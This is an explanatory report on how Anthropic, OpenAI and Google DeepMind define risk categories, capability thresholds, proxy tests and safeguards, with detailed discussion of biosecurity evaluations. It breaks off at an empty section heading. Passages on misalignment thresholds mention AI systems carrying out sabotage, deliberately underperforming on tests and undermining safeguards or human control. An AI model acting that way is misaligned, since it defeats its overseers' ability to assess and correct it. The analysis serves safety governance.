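# AI Labs' Risk Categories and the Harms They Are Meant to Track

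## What are the risk categories that AI labs use?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, called *frontier safety frameworks*, on the severe dangers those models might bring. Each framework lists a few kinds of danger, called *risk categories*. For each category, the company sets a level of model ability and describes what it will do when a model reaches that level. The categories used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and the loss of human control over AI.

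A risk category is different from the harm it is meant to track. If someone grows a virus with a chatbot's help and releases it, causing an epidemic, the harm is the illness and death, the full hospitals and the closed schools. No company can observe that epidemic in advance, so under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI checks whether a model gives meaningful help to a "novice", someone with basic relevant training, in making a known biological or chemical threat. A model could meet this threshold without an epidemic following, because nobody tries or because the attempt fails. An epidemic could also start with help from a model below the threshold, if the user were an expert. This leaves open how closely the categories follow the harms they stand for, and what happens to the harms they don't follow closely.

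The categories are slightly older than the frameworks. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined GPT-4 before its release for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber risk, risks from tool use and the ability to copy itself. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, OpenAI (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

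### The terms

*Harm* is actual damage to people, institutions or the environment, such as deaths in an epidemic, whether or not anyone has a category for it. The labs' frameworks cover only the most serious harms. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figure and uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, though for novel weapons Anthropic has in mind events at least comparable to COVID-19. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but quantifies neither.

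A *hazard* is something that can cause harm. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A vial of smallpox in a freezer is a hazard; the risk depends on the lock, who wants the vial and how many people are vaccinated. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people comes to ten expected deaths a year. A model with dangerous knowledge is a hazard, like the vial. A company can test what its model can do, so under the frameworks it starts from the hazard and reasons from there to the risk.

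That reasoning needs a *threat model*, a description of how an actor, or a model's own behaviour, could lead to a harm. In one example, a person with a biology degree asks a chatbot how to obtain a known pathogen, grows it and releases it in a crowded station. Some threat models involve no malicious user. The first one in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns AI systems in high-stakes settings that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

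A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known weapon, at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or further analysis. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them.

Companies use *proxy tests*, whose scores stand in for an ability or a harm that they cannot measure directly. For example, they do not want to have people make a weapon to find out whether a model can help them do it. A set of written questions about why a virus culture has failed would be a proxy test for practical help in the laboratory.

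*Uplift* is how much more a person or group can do with a model than with a stated baseline. If 10 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task with a search engine and 25 of another 100 finish it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends on the baseline, and companies use different ones. For novices, OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that the 2023 models already gave counts as uplift under the first two baselines but not the third. A baseline that moved forward every year would be even worse, because each new model could show little uplift even if the total increase over several years was large.

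A *safeguard* is a measure that makes harm less likely once a model has a dangerous ability. Examples include filters that block questions about growing pathogens and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026; its version list, updated on December 2, shows nothing newer (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's is version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. OpenAI's published thresholds date from version 2, dated April 15, 2025. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI kept using the thresholds in the meantime, and in *Path to Astra*, dated September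 1, it designated a model as Critical in cybersecurity for the first time.

Some terms in the table below are specific to one company. OpenAI uses "High" for a model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" for one that may open a route with no ready precedent. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for severe harm and Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for significant but less severe harm. A safety case is a checkable argument that safeguards have reduced a risk to an acceptable level. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a package of protections. The numbered security levels follow a scale that the research institute RAND developed for protecting model weights.

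| Company | Category and level | Threshold, in brief | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making or obtaining, and using, potentially catastrophic weapons | ASL-3 protections: filters, access controls, continual attempts to break the filters, stronger security |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can replace a scarce world-class specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
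| OpenAI | Biological and Chemical, High | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI | Biological and Chemical, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model with equipment completes the whole cycle alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
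| Google DeepMind | CBRN, TCL | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before release |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, CCL | Uplift to the same actors, with additional expected harm on a severe scale | The same review plus a safety case; security level 2+ |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | High-standard security; safeguards against misuse, and against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
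| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and runs novel attacks from a general goal | The same halt as for Biological and Chemical |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber, CCL | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Review with a safety case before release; security level 2+ |
| Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation, CCL (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Review with a safety case before release; security level 2+ |
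| Anthropic | Automated research in key domains | Models replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, reports with outside review |
| OpenAI | AI Self-improvement, High | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | High-standard security |
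| OpenAI | AI Self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | The same halt |
| Google DeepMind | AI research acceleration, CCL | Use of the model has sped AI progress up substantially from historical rates | Review with a safety case before release and high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | AI research automation, CCL | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The same review; security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
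| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Systems with wide access and heavy reliance on them could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Public reporting on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness, TCL | Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Periodic risk assessments; further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

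The commitments in the last column differ in strength, so the same ability can lead to a stop, a set of measures or a weighing of risks, depending on whose model has it. OpenAI's "halt" is an instruction to stop. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The table shows Anthropic's own plans. Google DeepMind's review before release may take into account that a rival's public model already has the same ability and weaker protections, in which case another release adds less risk.

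### One name, different contents

The labs differ most clearly on CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind's category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used the CBRN label for a threshold it added in March 2025, according to the version history of Anthropic (2026), but its current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities. It prioritizes the biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses their results as the indicator for the whole category, so a chemical danger would have to show up in the biological results. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats under "Research Categories", areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking. Of the three labs, therefore, only Google DeepMind includes nuclear weapons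 in a finding of "below the threshold" for weapons.

The AI research thresholds are broadly similar but differ greatly in how much acceleration they require. Anthropic's requires the pace of progress to double. OpenAI's Critical level requires roughly a fivefold speed-up or a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires a "substantial" speed-up but gives no number. OpenAI's wording is about a model, while Anthropic's also covers progress that the company expects. As Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold based on expected future models, although in a document dated one day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not.

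Anthropic's misalignment threshold is also odd because it depends partly on how a model is used. A model reaches the threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets. The same model could fall below the threshold in a lab that uses it to draft emails but reach it in a lab that lets it train its successor. OpenAI treats related abilities as Research Categories, including acting for long periods without supervision, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards.

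A single company can have two lists. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It sets risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is not one of the Tracked Categories in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach. The dangers are presumably the same whether or not OpenAI is writing for regulators, so a list of categories seems to depend on who has to use it as well as on what could go wrong.

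### What a good category has to do

A risk category has to track the harm it covers. What the company measures should rise when the danger of an epidemic rises, and only then. The category also has to be usable, which means that staff can test for it, record the results, compare them across models and attach a duty to them. The political scientist James C. Scott's word for this second quality is *legible*.

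A threshold that is close to the harm is often hard to measure. Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth and situational awareness is very close to the harm, a model that significantly undermines human control. But a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the definition is vague and that it is unclear which evaluations would settle whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's threshold, a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, is much easier to use, since anyone with the release dates and an agreed definition of a generation could check it. But faster research does no harm by itself. OpenAI is concerned that new abilities could then arrive faster than its oversight can deal with them, and release dates don't measure the state of that oversight.

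## How does a harm become something a company can check?

### Why organisations simplify

Scott opens *Seeing Like a State*, his 1998 book on legibility, with an example from forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue a forest would bring in each year. They measured the timber and left out most of what villagers took from the same land, such as fodder, fruit, resin and medicinal plants. Foresters then planted new forests in straight rows of Norway spruce to suit the measurements. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second grew much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that fed the soil. Officials in a distant capital needed some simplification of this sort to manage a forest, but they managed it as if it contained nothing but timber.

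Simplifying also protects the people who do it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers and fixed rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. When railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked the US Army Corps of Engineers' projects, such as dams and flood defences, the Corps responded with increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits. French state engineers had a more secure position and could rely more on their own judgement. AI companies are closer to the Corps, because few outsiders will take their word that a new model is safe. A score measured against last year's threshold is much easier to defend than a researcher's impression.

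To compare dangers, a company also has to put them on one scale. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines *commensuration* as comparing different things using a common metric. OpenAI does this when it lets either deaths or economic damage count as "severe harm". The company can then use the same threshold for a virus and a cyberattack, but the count doesn't record who dies, or whether the people who lose money can afford to. Espeland and Stevens analysed commensuration as a form of power, and whoever picks the scale does decide which differences to ignore.

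In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often can't judge an activity such as teaching or medical care directly, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors know how to check. Something similar can happen with AI. Under its May 2025 framework, Anthropic planned an outside review about once a year, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that the review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its procedures without judging whether the model was dangerous.

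### Impacts and harms

The closest match to the AI labs' problem comes from research on *impact assessments*, studies of a project's likely effects done before it is approved. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared assessments of environmental, fiscal and human rights effects with early proposals for assessing algorithms. They argued that an "impact" is a construct, an agreed way to describe and measure a real effect so that one party can answer to another for it. An assessor can apply these standard measures anywhere, even though the harms themselves depend on the circumstances of the people who suffer them.

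Water pollution is one of their examples. An assessor estimates how much of a pollutant a project will add to a river, compared with not building it. The assessment does not measure the harms themselves, which are disease, inedible crops and the loss of a clean river to enjoy. Linking the pollutant to those harms might take a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows its effects on the body and a psychologist who knows how exposed children learn. The world without the project works like the baseline in an uplift study, and nobody can observe that world either.

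Whether an impact leads to accountability depends on who judges it. Metcalf and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, argue that accountability requires an actor who gives an account and a forum that can question it and demand changes. A company that is both actor and forum can gradually define for itself what compliance means. The AI labs are close to this position because they write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean.

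Their most striking case is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company worked with a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effects on human rights there. Critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in a conflict that had forced 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants worked from a list of recognised rights. Under the right to security, they recorded that accounts used to spread hate speech or incite violence might escape detection and removal. They mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with something helpful that Facebook had done or could do, and did not mention the refugee crisis.

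### The case for categories

After the Myanmar assessment, and under public pressure, Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including those of its commander-in-chief. Nobody can separate the effect of the assessment from that of the pressure, and the removals came far too late for the refugees. Still, the assessment's list of impacts, though badly detached from the harm, gave people something to demand action on. Metcalf and colleagues accept the general point that people in different positions can act together on an effect only once they describe it in the same way, and that agreed categories let them do so.

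Facial recognition provides better evidence. The Gender Shades project, led by the researcher Joy Buolamwini, measured the error rates of commercial systems, which were highest for women with dark skin. An error rate is not a harm in the way that a wrongful arrest is. But a year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji compared the audited systems with others that nobody had audited, and found that the audited ones were significantly less biased. The audited companies weren't chosen at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that the audit caused the difference, but it suggests that outsiders can change what companies build by measuring something narrow and checkable.

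Scott's argument allows for this too. A state that can find its citizens in a register can more easily tax and conscript them, but also vaccinate them. Critics often complain that the labs' frameworks are not legible enough, which is the opposite of Scott's complaint. Stelling and colleagues objected to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A company could hardly break a promise that was only to take catastrophic harm seriously. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues noted that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

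### From an epidemic to a safeguard

The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's biological and chemical category, because OpenAI has published most of them. Each step makes the danger easier to check but leaves out part of it.

The harm is an epidemic. OpenAI's threat model for the High level describes a more specific danger, in which non-state actors use known threats to carry out biological or chemical terror attacks more often. This leaves out governments with weapons programmes and well-meaning researchers who cause laboratory accidents by following a chatbot's bad advice. It also largely leaves out slow effects. If chatbots spread laboratory skills through a population over twenty years, the danger might grow steadily without any event that the threat model describes.

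An attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, money, materials, skill and a population without enough protection. A company can test only what the model contributes, which is mostly skill. So when it turns a threat model into a capability it can test, it leaves out the number of people who might try, the price of laboratory equipment and the stock of vaccines, and changes in these don't affect the model's test results.

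A model's ability rises gradually, but a company's duty to act has to start at some point, so the company sets a threshold. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Models slightly below it trigger no duty, however many there are. The wording also hides disagreement, since two experts could agree on everything a model did for a novice but not on whether the help was meaningful.

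Then the company needs proxy tests. OpenAI's cover five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions are about fixing laboratory processes that have gone wrong. For its automated tests, OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached the threshold. It can add what it calls "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts, to check whether the automated scores can be trusted. These checks address *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A good written answer about a failed virus culture is some evidence of practical help, but it doesn't test the weeks of patient work or the manual skill involved. Tests can also underestimate a model if the testers don't find the best way to prompt it. OpenAI therefore tests versions that rarely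 refuse, with the best tools available, and still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the test results and any other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. This process reduces a range of scores and expert opinions to one finding, which hides much of the uncertainty. Careful wording can preserve some of it. A *rule-out* is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold, and in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not make that finding about its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until September 1, but the doubt was enough for the company to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, according to its *Pacing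 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

The last step is to choose safeguards. Against malicious users, OpenAI looks for evidence that they cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. It picks a way to measure each safeguard and a level that counts as effective. The company may end up measuring how often a filter blocks a forbidden question, which is only indirectly related to the risk of an epidemic. OpenAI's staff and leadership also decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the people who would fall ill have no formal part in that decision.

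### One test score, two different dangers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year try to start an epidemic, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year. A company then releases a model that scores ten points higher than the previous one on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

| Invented case | Success rate per attempt | Expected deaths a year | Deaths added |
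|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 100 | |
| New model, if attempts mostly fail outside the laboratory | 0.11% | 110 | 10 |
| New model, if attempts mostly fail in the laboratory | 1% | 1,000 | 900 |

The score rises by the same amount in both of the new model's rows, but one row has 90 times as many added deaths as the other. This could happen because an attempt's chance of success is the chance that the laboratory work succeeds multiplied by the chance that everything else does. If the laboratory work succeeds half the time and everything else 0.2% of the time, 0.1% of attempts succeed, and help that raises the laboratory figure to 55% raises the total only to 0.11%. If the laboratory work instead succeeds 1% of the time and everything else 10% of the time, 0.1% of attempts still succeed, but help that raises the laboratory figure to 10% raises the total to 1%. The company can't tell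 from the test score which situation it is in. It needs to know where attempts fail, which it has to learn from the threat model.

The score also doesn't measure how many people try. If the new model encouraged ten more people to try, expected deaths would double to 200 even if it didn't raise anyone's chance of success.

Waiting for real attacks would not quickly show how large the danger is either. If there were ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of a decade without one would be about 90%. At a 1% success rate, it would still be about 37%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore be fairly weak evidence that the danger was small, which is a good reason to use proxy tests despite their faults.

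### What OpenAI's five criteria leave out

A company does all of this only for dangers it has decided to track. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for that decision, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. To become a Tracked Category, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Each criterion excludes certain harms by definition.

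OpenAI counts a danger as *plausible* only if it can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. This requirement keeps the company from spending effort on vague fears, but it also excludes harms that nobody can trace in advance, such as a financial crash caused by thousands of AI systems reacting to one another. OpenAI's Tracked Categories leave out models' ability to copy themselves and to act alone for long periods because the threat models were not yet mature enough.

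*Measurable* means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI gave several reasons for not tracking nuclear weapons, including that fissile material is hard to get and that nobody can fully study the weapons' development outside a classified setting. Secrecy makes the danger harder to measure but doesn't reduce it. The Canadian company Cohere used similar reasoning. Stelling and colleagues reported that it excluded nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks partly because the research on them was methodologically immature.

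OpenAI counts a harm as *severe* if it reaches the company's figures for deaths, injuries or economic damage. An attack that kills 200 people does not qualify, however likely it is. Twelve such attacks in a year would kill 2,400 people, but it is unclear whether they would qualify together, because the definition gives no time period and doesn't specify whether the deaths must come from one event.

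The *net new* criterion covers outcomes that nobody could have brought about with the tools available in 2021 at the same scale, with the same kind of actor or for the same cost. It excludes existing harms that AI merely continues, such as a fraud in which a chatbot writes letters the fraudster would otherwise have written. Whether an outcome counts as net new can depend on how it is described. A ransomware attack on a hospital is not net new, but a teenager's ransomware attack on 500 hospitals in one night probably is.

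Finally, people must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to put it right. This *instantaneous or irremediable* criterion excludes damage that builds up slowly but could still be repaired. If doctors who rely on AI gradually lost the ability to diagnose patients without it, medical schools could in principle retrain them. The criterion would exclude this harm even if no school did so, because it depends only on whether a remedy is feasible. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying it did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which ones.

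A second invented example shows how a catastrophe category can miss deaths spread across many people. Suppose 100 million people ask a chatbot for health advice, and the advice raises each person's chance of dying each year by one in 100,000. That comes to 1,000 deaths a year, as many as in the worst row of the table above, but no single event is large enough to count as a catastrophe. The increase would also be hard to notice. If 500 of every 100,000 users would have died that year anyway, 501 would die with the advice.

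Over three years the chatbot would kill 3,000 people, so it might well meet OpenAI's figure for severe harm. It would probably fail the *instantaneous or irremediable* criterion, since the deaths build up gradually and the company could correct the model at any point. It would also fall outside California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which counts deaths from a single incident. OpenAI's reasonable answer is that it deals with many lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work and set a high bar so that the worst dangers would get enough attention. The same chatbot might also save more people than it killed, but the Preparedness Framework would not require OpenAI to find out, because its tests and duties apply only to tracked categories.

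### How well companies document the links

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, published the most detailed check of these links in December 2025 and have revised it since. They rated the frameworks that twelve companies had published, as promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

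Some of the criteria correspond closely to the steps from harm to safeguard:

| Step | What the raters looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to threat model | Risk modelling: how a danger could turn into harm | Meta 41%, xAI 31%, the others 4% to 29% |
| Threat model to capability | Attention to changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25%, the others 10% or less |
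| Threshold wording | Thresholds with numbers | Eight of twelve at 10% or less |
| Proxy test | Outside vetting of test methods | None above 25% |
| Judgement | A clear procedure for decisions on development and release | Ten of twelve at 50% or more |
| Safeguard | Proof that safeguards against misuse are good enough for the threshold | None above 25% |

The companies gave much better descriptions of how they would make decisions than of the evidence for those decisions. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal paths in their risk modelling, and the raters considered xAI's five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the best example in the industry. No company published probability and severity scores for its scenarios, so an outsider could not use a company's own figures to do even the crude calculation in the epidemic example.

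Outside validation was rarer still. The raters singled out Anthropic for mentioning outside validation of its threat models, but only in audits of its security, not for its main risk categories. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting third parties repeat their capability tests, and both could still decide whether to allow it. All twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

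These are ratings of documents, and a company may do more, or less, than it writes down. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group review and approve a threat model for every Tracked Category, so it presumably has more detailed ones than it publishes. A rating can also overstate what a company does. xAI came second on risk modelling but scored only 5% on how it treats risks, and it released Grok 4 without reporting its test results, despite a commitment to share them. The raters also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could earn a high score for a clear threshold that is far too lenient.

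A company's score also depends on the criteria used. The criteria here come from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the ratings, and SaferAI helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The raters disclosed their role at G42 and published their reasons for every score. They ranked Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while another project, AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

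Some of the scores are also out of date. The raters assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company has since rewritten. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which includes thresholds for harmful manipulation and loss of control, also appears to be newer than the version they rated. The study is good evidence that companies had published little about these links by late 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how the companies compare now.

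## How well do the weapons thresholds track biological and chemical harm?

SaferAI's ratings measure how well companies describe the link between their tests and the harm, not whether that link holds. For biological weapons, there is a fair amount of evidence on whether it holds, because researchers have tested models on tasks ranging from written questions to two months of work in a real laboratory. Models do very well on the written questions, but in the largest laboratory trial, which came closest to the danger, models from mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help.

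### Questions about laboratory problems

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on the tests it ran. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 28, 2026) reports a score of 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. Expert virologists averaged 0.221. Anthropic treats a model's ability as notable once it reaches the expert average, and Opus 4.8 scored more than twice that threshold.

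The experts had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialties, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI of eight companies' tests. Ho and Berg consider this test more informative than the other common ones because its questions concern practical troubleshooting and are hard to look up. In part of LAB-Bench, a rival test, the model has to find errors that the question writers put into published protocols, but a real attacker could just read the correct version.

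Even in a good question, someone has already noticed that an experiment failed, worked out which observations matter and described them in technical language. The score measures diagnosis of the failure, but not whether a novice would have noticed it. Like any written test, this one also doesn't measure manual skill, access to materials or intent. SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, says it is an open question how performance on benchmarks translates into real-world risk.

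Ho and Berg point out that low scores are much easier to interpret than high ones. A model that fails basic virology questions probably can't guide an attacker, so a low score is fairly good evidence that the model isn't dangerous in this way. A high score could mean serious danger or just skill at answering test questions. In early 2023 models mostly scored below experts on the public tests, but by mid-2025 they clearly outscored experts on most of them. The companies therefore now rarely get low scores, which were the most informative result. Even so, question tests still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's when Ho and Berg counted.

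Some newer tests are closer to everyday research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 6, 2026) introduced 100 tasks on reading raw experimental data, on the grounds that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, hid what the scientists did next and asked AI agents to choose. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. That weakness probably matters more for CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, than for CB-1, its threshold for known ones. Someone inventing a weapon has to make such decisions much more often than someone following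 known instructions.

### Longer tasks

Anthropic also gives models long virology tasks to complete with tools, and it scores the whole result. These tasks are more like a real project than single questions are, but they still take place entirely on a computer.

| What the test scores | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
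| First long virology task | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Getting DNA designs past safety screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Opus 4.8 fell just short on one long task and passed the other. It would have passed both if the pass mark had been 0.75. Anthropic concluded that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model meets CB-1, but that the results were consistent with the model giving significant help to people with a basic technical background. Anthropic applied the CB-1 protections anyway.

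Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was below CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It had already judged Mythos Preview to be below CB-2 after a fuller set of tests that included expert testers and uplift trials. Opus 4.8 seemed no more capable, so Anthropic ran only automated tests on it. This is reasonable as long as the tests rank the two models correctly, but in two cases Opus 4.8 scored higher.

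One was the screening test in the table. Anthropic believes that its automatic grader wrongly penalised a sensible approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't use that test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The other tested how well models predict what unpublished biological sequences do. Opus 4.8 did better overall, so Anthropic added a measure that covers only the sequences with the highest predicted scores, since those are the ones a designer would make. Opus 4.8 did worse on that measure. Both explanations are plausible, but a company may look much harder for faults in an unwelcome score than in a welcome one.

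The sequence test also has a human baseline of 57 specialists whom the company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. Opus 4.8 scored above the specialists' 90th percentile at prediction but below their 75th at designing new sequences. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient" for designing novel biology. It also acknowledges that how far measured uplift translates into real risk depends on hands-on laboratory knowledge, practical constraints on attackers and obstacles to acquiring materials, which "remain difficult to quantify".

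OpenAI has the same difficulty with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate groups of tests for the High and Critical levels in biology. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes a description of a new test in which the firm Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory on its own. The work involved harmless organisms, would have taken weeks in a real laboratory, and included recovering from mistakes. OpenAI does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for how much help would be concerning. The simulation is much closer to the harm than the virology questions are, but it lacks their clear threshold.

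OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with dangerous ideas from open-ended prompts. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is broadly consistent with this. SecureBio considered the model highly capable but saw mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biology.

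### People with a model, at a computer

An uplift trial tests people using a model, rather than the model alone. In 2025 Anthropic had participants draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude Opus 4 and some with only the internet. According to Ho and Berg, the internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic considered a fivefold improvement a sign of significant additional risk. The group with the model did better, but by less than fivefold.

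How reassuring this is depends on the scale. Five times 25% is 125%, so if scores were capped at 100%, no group could have reached the mark, however dangerous the model. Ho and Berg could not tell whether scores were capped there, because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the grading rubric. Keeping the rubric secret may keep dangerous details from attackers, but it's hard to see what they would learn from the maximum score. The trial also tested only written plans for acquiring a weapon, and graders can't tell from even a good plan whether its author could carry it out.

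In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of computer tasks and found that novices with models did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific or technical training and programming experience did the coding and agent tasks, typically one each. These groups are small. The study also used eight existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and if a novice copies the model's answer into the form, the trial mostly measures the model a second time.

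### Novices in a real laboratory

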